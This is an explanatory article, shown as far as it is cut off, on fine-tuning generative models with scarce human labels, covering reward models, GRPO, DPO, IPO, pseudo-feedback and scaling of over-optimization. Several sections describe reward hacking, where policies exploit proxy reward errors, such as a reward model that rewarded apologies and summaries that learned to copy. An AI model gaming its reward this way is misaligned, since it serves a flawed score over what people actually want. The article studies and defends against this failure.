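# Reinforcement fine-tuning of generative models with few human labels: overfitting and pseudo-feedback

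## What is reinforcement fine-tuning, and where do human labels enter it?

Reinforcement fine-tuning adjusts a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, after its main training. The model produces outputs, a scoring process gives each one a number, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers need this stage because the main training only fits the model to a large amount of existing text or pictures, which is a different aim from producing outputs that people find helpful, correct or attractive.

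The scores usually depend on labels from people, who compare two answers, rate a picture or write the solution to a problem. These labels are expensive and slow to collect, and developers who have few of them can supplement or replace them with scores that a model produces. Pseudo-feedback is the general term for these model-produced scores.

### Policies, prompts and outputs

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model fits this description because it writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the situation as the prompt plus everything written so far, the action as the next token, and the policy as the model itself. The probability of a whole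 output $y$ for a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of its token probabilities.

Because the model draws its tokens at random from these probabilities, the same prompt can yield many different outputs. Training depends on this variety because an algorithm can favor better outputs over worse ones only if the model produces both. The score normally arrives once, when the output is complete, so practitioners usually treat the entire output as a single action with a single reward (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

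### What people supply, and what it costs

The most common kind of human label is a comparison: an annotator reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Meta's developers used comparisons for their Llama 2 chat models, mainly because the format let them collect a wider variety of prompts (*Llama 2*, 2023). A rating is a score for one output on its own. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used an existing aesthetic scorer trained on 176,000 human ratings of images from 1 to 10. People can also supply a correct answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and a program then checks each output against it. The usual rule, as described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), gives a reward of 1 if the output's answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise.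 Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Estimates of what a comparison costs vary widely. Lambert puts a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates 1.30 dollars, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least 60,000 dollars for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The project behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) paid less, an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair, but its annotators needed up to five minutes per pair and the work took about nine months.

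Ratings can be cheaper. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), workers paid 18 dollars an hour supplied 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons for about 1,000 dollars, or about 17 cents per judgment. The price of a known answer depends mostly on whether one already exists. The roughly 144,000 training questions in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) came from data related to two established mathematics collections, but experts have to write new problems at the edge of what models can do. Lambert observes that buyers of mathematics and coding labels have to book vendors weeks ahead.

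These sums are large compared with the cost of some kinds of training. According to *Balancing the Budget* (2025), supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a graphics processor that rented for 1.75 dollars an hour. At the 50 cents to a dollar per example that the paper cites, human annotation of the same set would cost 5,000 to 10,000 dollars. Reinforcement learning needs more computation because the model has to generate many outputs during training, but the labels remain a substantial expense.

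A paid label also doesn't settle which response is better, because another person may disagree. Banerjee and colleagues had two people judge the same 50 pairs of responses for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80 percent of the pairs for helpfulness and 60 percent for summaries, compared with about 50 percent expected from random choices.

The forms of supervision also differ in how many outputs one label can be used to evaluate. A comparison covers only the two outputs that the annotator read, whereas developers can use a known answer to score every attempt the model makes at that problem. To evaluate other outputs using comparisons, developers need a model that generalizes from them.

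### The standard pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of training on comparisons. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Developers sample pairs of outputs from this starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and ask people to choose between them. They also use it as the reference for measuring how much the model changes later. Lambert reports that for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

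The next step is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number $r$. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model. Nobody has told them what the right numbers are, so they need an assumption that connects scores to choices. The Bradley-Terry model provides it:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

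Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two outputs have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split among annotators. If A's score is one point higher, it predicts that people prefer A about 73 percent of the time, and a two-point lead raises this to about 88 percent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

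Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the chosen output scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Lambert notes that practitioners commonly train on the comparisons for only one pass, because further passes risk overfitting.

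In the last step the reward model takes over from the annotators. The policy generates outputs for new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over outputs that the policy produces. Suppose the starting model gives two possible answers equal probability. If training shifts the split to 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is about 0.37. If the policy ends up giving only one of the answers, it is about 0.69. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized, and developers sometimes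 use the term "divergence budget" for the amount of divergence they will accept to raise the reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of output on which the reward model is accurate, and that it also preserves variety, since without it the policy may settle on a few high-scoring answers.

### GRPO

The algorithm still has to decide how strongly to reinforce each sampled output. A score of 0.8 is good news if the policy usually gets 0.3 on that prompt, and bad news if it usually gets 0.95. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), handles this by training a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper alternative called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of outputs for the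 same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of output $i$, meaning how much better it did than its group, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If a group contains four answers to one mathematics problem and only the first and last are correct, the mean score is 0.5, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The standard deviation is also 0.5, using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size.

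| Sample | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Every token in samples 1 and 4 receives an advantage of +1, so the update makes those tokens more probable in their contexts and the tokens in samples 2 and 3 less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can improve the objective by moving a token's probability away from its value when it was sampled. GRPO also subtracts the KL penalty directly in its training objective.

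The normalization has some consequences for scarce labels. If only one of the four answers were correct, its advantage would be about +1.73 and the others would get −0.58 each, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when it is rare. If all four answers scored the same, every advantage would be zero. Problems that are far too easy or far too hard for the current policy therefore supply little signal, as *RePO* (2025) points out. The formula also does not depend on where the scores came from, so a reward based on a false answer produces advantages just as large as one based on a true answer.

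### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip most of this machinery. The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, that relation expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

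The extra term is very hard to compute, but the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Substituting the rest, written $s(y)$ below, into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), where $y_w$ is the output the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\right), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

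Training averages this over all pairs. DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop, so it does not need to generate outputs during training. It still uses the preference pairs and the starting model, and $\beta$ still controls how strongly training holds the policy near that model. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, although it has the same objective. When the set of human comparisons is fixed, DPO also loses an advantage of the full pipeline, whose reward model can score new outputs that no annotator has seen.

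### Image generators as policies

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. The algorithms above need the probability that the model produces a particular image, which is hard to compute. Black and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each denoising step as an action. The situation is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The network predicts the center of a bell-shaped distribution and the sampler draws the next image from it, so the probability of each step is easy to calculate. Only the finished picture receives a reward, and training applies that reward to every step that produced it.

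Many newer image generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise to image and the sampler follows it. Once the initial noise is fixed, the path is also fixed, so reinforcement learning has no alternatives to choose between. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds fresh noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images at each noise level unchanged. GRPO then works as it does for text, with a group of images for one prompt in place of a group of answers. The KL penalty becomes a weighted squared distance between the directions predicted by the fine-tuned and original networks. To save computation, Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps when generating training images and the usual 40 when testing. *AdaGRPO* (2026) still adds noise in this way, though *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) describes a method that does not need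 to.

Human supervision takes the same forms for images as for text. To reward general appeal, Liu and colleagues used PickScore, an existing reward model fitted to human comparisons of images. When they dropped the KL penalty on this task, image quality stayed high but the images became far less varied. For counting, the prompt contains the correct answer. If it asks for four objects and an automatic object detector finds three, the reward is 0.75. Scripts can generate such prompts in bulk, so the correct answers take almost no effort to obtain.

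### Proxy reward, gold reward and pseudo-feedback

A reward model is fitted to people's comparisons and then scores outputs in their place. Training maximizes this score, called the proxy reward, as a substitute for the people's own judgment, called the gold reward. Past some point, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking.

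Having people measure the gold reward throughout training would be expensive, so experimenters often use a large reward model in their place. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a 6-billion-parameter model labeled the comparisons, and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. This allows the gold reward to be measured exactly, but it leaves out whatever is specific to human judgment.

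Pseudo-feedback is a training signal that a model produces in place of a human judgment or a known answer. It has four main sources:

- Agreement among samples: the policy answers the same question many times, and training treats the most frequent answer as correct.
- The model's own confidence: the reward comes from the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own outputs, or from its own prediction errors, with no outside judge.
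- A reward model trained on a few labels: developers fit it to a small human-labeled set and use it to label or score a much larger set of outputs.
- An outside AI judge: a separate model compares or scores the outputs according to written instructions.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that standard RLHF is already a form of semi-supervised learning, because labeled outputs train the reward model while unlabeled ones improve the policy. Training the reward model on only a few labels differs from this only in degree, in that each human label has more influence on the reward model.

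Much of the interest in outside judges comes from their low price. Banerjee and colleagues generated and labeled synthetic pairs for one to two cents each, even though their judge voted 32 times on every pair. The candidates appeared in random order, and the majority vote decided the label. On average, 92 percent of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, and 88 percent on a summarization pair. The researchers caution that this consistency does not establish that the judge's choices match human preferences. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. The difference matters because collecting more labels tends to average out independent mistakes, but not a bias that runs through all of a judge's labels.

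## How can training on too few human labels make a model worse?

With only a few labels, developers learn less about what people want, so a smaller improvement is the natural thing to expect. But the outcome can also be a model whose outputs people like less than those of the model it started from. Three different failures can contribute:

- Misestimated quality: the reward model learned from few comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong before reinforcement learning begins.
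- Over-optimization: training moves the policy toward outputs whose scores are too high, until the gold reward falls.
- Memorization: the policy fits its particular training prompts or preference pairs, and the changes don't carry over to new ones.

### Overfitting and over-optimization

A reward model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its few comparisons, and a policy overfits when it memorizes its prompts. Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization. An overfitted model improves on its training examples but gets worse on held-out examples of the same task. In over-optimization, the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but that reward no longer reflects what people want.

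Developers can tell memorization from over-optimization by scoring outputs for prompts that the policy never trained on. If the proxy reward rose on the training prompts but not on the new ones, the policy memorized. If it rose on both while people's ratings fell, the policy over-optimized. Checking the reward model takes a separate set of human comparisons. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one model and measured it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer appeared on the second. This test catches errors that arose by chance in one half of the data, but it misses errors that both halves share.

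### Random error only shrinks the gain

Suppose the gold and proxy scores of a model's outputs follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation $c$, and measure each score in standard deviations from its average. A developer samples 16 outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, a procedure called best-of-n sampling. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each standard deviation of proxy score predicts $c$ standard deviations of gold score, so

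$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold gain}] = 1.77\,c$$

The developer gains 1.59 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.9, 0.88 when it is 0.5, and 0.18 when it is 0.1. Fewer labels lower the correlation and therefore the gain, but the expected gain is never negative while the correlation is positive.

Selecting the best of more samples doesn't change this. The best of 1,000 samples averages 3.24 standard deviations on the proxy, which gives a gold gain of 1.62 at a correlation of 0.5. The gap between the two scores grows from 0.88 to 1.62, but the outputs still improve. A widening gap between proxy and gold reward therefore doesn't by itself show that training is doing harm.

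The same holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows that for Gaussian rewards, the largest possible gain at a KL divergence of $D$ is $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations. For the correlated pair above, the gold gain would be $c\sqrt{2D}$, which keeps rising as $D$ grows.

### A lucky output can get an unlimited score

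The Gaussian example assumes that the proxy is equally reliable for every output. In practice, some kinds of output receive very few comparisons.

Suppose people compare two outputs with the same reference output, whose score we set to zero. A good output wins 60 of its 100 comparisons, and an unusual output wins both of its two. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives the good output a score of $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41. If the unusual output has score $r$, its loss is $-2\log\sigma(r)$, which is 0.63 at a score of 1, 0.013 at 5 and 0.0001 at 10. The loss keeps falling as the score rises, so no finite score minimizes it.

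Even with the KL penalty, the policy's probability of producing the unusual output approaches 1 as that output's score grows, because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the exact solution eventually outweighs the other factors, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Winning two comparisons is weak evidence that an output is good. An output that people prefer to the reference only 30 percent of the time has a 9 percent chance of winning twice. Among 1,000 such outputs, about 90 would win both comparisons.

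*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) analyzes a similar case with three possible outputs, whose gold scores are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the best output 1,000 times with the second but only once with the third. The third output has a 27 percent chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, the fitted model scores it infinitely higher than the best output.

The underlying weakness remains in practice, even though reward models don't keep a separate score for every output and developers stop training before any score becomes infinite. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that comparisons record which output people preferred but not by how much, so proxy and gold scores can differ by any amount even when the Bradley-Terry loss is at its minimum.

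### When the gold reward falls

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the change in gold reward $r^*$ when training finds the best policy for a proxy $r$:

$$\text{gold gain} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r^*,\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

The second quantity is the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability. If $\beta$ is large, this factor rises almost linearly with the proxy score, so the gain depends on the ordinary correlation between proxy and gold scores. If $\beta$ is small, training puts nearly all the probability on the few outputs with the highest proxy scores, so the gain depends on whether those outputs also have high gold scores.

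A three-output example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the difference. The starting model produces two ordinary outputs 49 percent of the time each, with gold scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The remaining 2 percent goes to a poor output with a gold score of 0.4, which has the highest proxy score, 0.64, because of a spurious feature. Applying the exact solution at different penalties gives these averages:

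| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 3.90 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from the mediocre output to the good one, and both the proxy reward and the true reward rise. Once the mediocre output has nearly disappeared, training can raise the proxy reward further only by making the poor output more likely. The proxy is wrong from the start, but its error has little effect while the poor output is rare.

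The error in this example comes from a flawed proxy, but scarce labels can easily cause the same error. If people compare 50 random pairs of outputs from this model, the poor output will appear about twice. The model truly gets worse only if the proxy greatly overrates outputs that people seldom compared.

Average accuracy on held-out comparisons can therefore be misleading. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) makes the general point that the error that matters is the error on the outputs that optimization selects. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that, for language models, accuracy on RewardBench2, a public test of reward models, poorly predicted which reward model would produce the better policy, and the correlation was negative. Accuracy on the prompts used for policy training was a better predictor.

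The overrated feature can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologizing, its reward rose, and training collapsed.

### Early evidence from summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used human judges to test how optimizing against a reward model affects summaries of Reddit posts. The OpenAI researchers trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using PPO with different KL penalties, and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, people liked them less, although the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with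 human preferences.

The researchers also trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, so the full eightfold increase raised it by only about 3.3 points. Each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8 points. These figures measure accuracy on ordinary summaries, not how far a policy can safely be optimized against the reward model.

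Some of the remaining errors were systematic. When people edited summaries to improve them and made them shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. A policy can exploit this bias toward longer summaries on every prompt.

### The case for pessimistic estimates

If the danger comes from outputs with high scores and little evidence, one answer is to lower the scores of outputs in proportion to the uncertainty about them. Instead of maximizing the estimate $\hat r$, training maximizes

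$$\hat r(x,y) - \kappa\, u(x,y)$$

where $u$ measures the uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets how cautious to be. Researchers call this pessimism. In the example with two wins out of two, a pessimistic developer could rank outputs by the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the win rate. That is about 51 percent for the good output, which won 60 of 100, and only 22 percent for the unusual one. The good output now comes first.

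*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a theoretical example with four possible outputs. In it, the policy that picks the output with the highest best-fitting score falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. Even when the scores are accurate on average, a single badly estimated output can make the policy choose wrongly. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons.

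The guarantee assumes that the comparisons cover the best output reasonably well. A pessimistic method can't distinguish an excellent output that people rarely compared from a poor one that won its few comparisons by luck, so it gives up some possible improvement for safety. The guarantee also assumes bounded scores. In the 2024 paper, Zhu and colleagues simulated problems with 10 and 20 outputs and 60 comparisons, and the pessimistic method still over-optimized. They suggest that this happened because the scores were unbounded, since subtracting a finite penalty from an almost unlimited score changes little. For neural networks, estimating the uncertainty is also difficult and takes a lot of computation.

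### Why DPO has no finite optimum on pairs labeled once

In DPO, the score that can grow without limit comes from the policy itself. The loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ is the margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected outputs. If ten people judge the same pair and eight prefer $y_w$, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With a single label there are no opposing votes, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. Training can keep enlarging the margin by pushing the rejected output's probability toward zero.

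*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that changing $\beta$ doesn't solve this. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in probabilities produces a given margin, but the best margin is still infinite. The problem can arise even when people disagree, because if 80 percent of them prefer an output, three annotators will all choose it about half the time.

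Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the margin a finite target of one half:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\frac{m}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO's loss rises if training overshoots the target. If the starting model gives two outputs equal probability and the labels always favor the first, DPO moves toward producing the first output 100 percent of the time at every value of $\beta$. IPO stops at 62 percent when $\beta$ is 1 and at 99.3 percent when $\beta$ is 0.1, so the penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

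In one test, the researchers labeled each pair among three outputs once, with consistent preferences. DPO converged on the winning output at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the starting policy when the penalty was strong. The researchers used toy problems with three or four outputs and left language models to future work. IPO doesn't correct a mistaken label; it only limits how far the policy moves in the wrong direction.

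Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the full pipeline may be more robust because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite scores that would fit the labels perfectly. DPO lacks this protection because it trains no separate reward model, although stopping training early can replace some of it.

### KL penalties

The most common defense is a stronger KL penalty (a larger $\beta$). If the proxy overrates an output by one point, that error multiplies the output's weight in the exact solution by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this exponential dependence to explain why reward hacking appears when developers weaken the penalty.

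But the penalty measures how far the policy has moved, not whether the reward is reliable there. In the three-output example, switching entirely to the poor output gives a divergence of only 3.9, because the starting model already produced it 2 percent of the time. A limit tight enough to prevent this can also block useful changes, which seems to have happened in an experiment in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and GPT-4 as the judge, stopping training when a detector found signs of reward hacking gave better results than a standard reward model with a KL penalty. The paper attributes the penalty's weaker results to the restricted range of policies it allows.

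*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that aggressively optimizing an imperfect proxy inevitably harms true quality at high divergence. The Gaussian example shows that this harm is not mathematically inevitable, but it is a sensible working assumption for reward models trained on few labels, because their errors are unlikely to be as evenly spread as in that example.

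### Early stopping

Developers can stop training early for the reward model, the policy, or both. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu and colleagues show why very short training helps the reward model. In their simplified model, if all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent makes the difference between two outputs' scores proportional to the difference in their wins minus losses. In the earlier example, the good output has 20 more wins than losses and the unusual one has only 2 more, so the good output scores higher at first, but further training reverses the order.

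Stopping training this early also leaves the well-supported scores far from their correct values. The method that gives the paper its name tries to avoid this by replacing each label, after every pass through the data, with a mixture of the old label and the model's current prediction. Scores with many comparisons have time to reach the right level, while labels for rare comparisons move toward an even split before they have much effect. The experiments used reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, with a 6-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. Standard training began to overfit after one or two passes, and a policy trained on the resulting reward model over-optimized within a few thousand steps. With the new method, the reward measured by the gold-standard model kept growing.

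Stopping training at the right time requires some measure of the gold reward. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes monitoring scores on downstream evaluations and ending runs that show over-optimization. In simulation, this method identified such runs with 98 percent precision and a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent. The paper leaves tests on real training runs to future work.

People can also evaluate the model, but this uses up scarce labels. A win rate measured with 100 comparisons has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints measured independently this way has a standard error of about 7 points, so a fall from 60 to 55 percent would be hard to distinguish from chance.

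### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, so that an output can't score highly by exploiting the error of just one. How well this works depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the number of independent models that would reduce error as much as $J$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$:

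$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones, ten are worth about 1.8, and no number of models would be worth more than two.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models outperformed single reward models, and that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. Reward hacking persisted, however, because all the members made some of the same errors.

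Scarce labels make the models in an ensemble more likely to share errors. If every model trains on the same two wins for the unusual output, they all learn to overrate it. Giving each model a different random sample of the comparisons doesn't fix this, because some samples will include a win and others won't, but none will include a loss. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that the members' average reward would produce. If that average is biased, adding models only brings the policy closer to the biased result.

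Disagreement among the models, which developers sometimes treat as a warning sign, shows only the errors that differ between them. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone aren't enough to detect an error that all the models share, since the scores would be the same if the outputs were as good as the models rated them. Detecting it requires an outside measure of quality, such as new human labels on the trained policy's current outputs.

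## How does the achievable improvement grow with the number of human comparisons?

Experiments since 2019 suggest that the first few thousand human comparisons improve a model a great deal, and that each further gain requires a multiple of the labels already collected. A formula from 2026 offers an explanation for this pattern.

### Early results with human judges

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model using annotators' choices of the best of four outputs. In two of the tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Judges preferred continuations from models trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description. Increasing the number of choices to 20,000 added little,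 as judges preferred the resulting models to the 5,000-choice ones only 52 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 53 percent for description.

Summarization went less well. With 60,000 labels, the models mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Judges preferred the results to summaries written by people, but preferred the first three sentences of the source to both. Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model on each. They had told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and they suspect that some annotators used copying as a quick check for accuracy. More labels from the same annotators would probably have reinforced the copying.

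Ziegler and colleagues also compared labels collected before training with labels collected during it, on the current model's outputs. For style, the timing made no difference. For summaries, judges preferred the model whose labels were collected during training, by 64 to 36 percent on Reddit posts and 65 to 35 percent on news. The researchers warn that a similar gap in automatic scores on the news articles may be largely noise, because results varied a lot between training runs. This variation also makes their comparison of label counts harder to interpret. The 60,000-label model beat the 30,000-label model on news but lost to it on Reddit posts.

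A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons is easier to measure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted this formula to human judgments of helpfulness, for a reward model with $P$ parameters trained on $D$ comparisons:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

With natural logarithms, each doubling of the data adds about one percentage point, close to the 1.1 points that Stiennon and colleagues measured on summaries. However, a developer can't use accuracy alone to predict how much the policy will improve. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger and more diverse datasets improved reward models, but that larger reward models brought only modest gains in policy training.

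### Measuring the whole curve with a gold model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a gold reward model in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as the winner. They trained proxy reward models on these labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

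Two formulas fit the results. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold reward relative to the starting policy is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In the best-of-n formula, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how quickly the curve bends down. This $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the KL penalty. The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, it would peak at a KL divergence of 4 and return to its starting value at 16. The researchers chose this formula using data up to a divergence of about 6, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to about 10.

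Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that works for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but Gao and colleagues found no pattern as clean for the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them barely raised the gold reward. Larger reward models did not pass this threshold with noticeably fewer comparisons, although the researchers mention that some of their other internal results contradict this.

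Training for more steps on a small dataset did not substitute for collecting more comparisons. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons take as many steps as one pass over 8,000, but the extra passes left the gold reward unchanged after optimization, while the extra data raised it substantially. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. The loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons.

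The threshold probably depends on the model that learns from the labels. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on comparisons labeled by two newer gold models. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached about 80 percent accuracy with 3,000 pairs and 87 percent with 20,000. A Llama 3.2 model with about a billion parameters needed 20,000 pairs to reach 80 percent. The researchers kept only pairs that the gold models could separate, which may have raised the accuracy of both models, but the Qwen3 model still matched the Llama model with less than a sixth of the pairs.

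### A ceiling on the gain

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias relate improvement to the amount of data. They treat fine-tuning as a selection problem in which the policy has to pick a good response from many candidates, using information from the comparisons.

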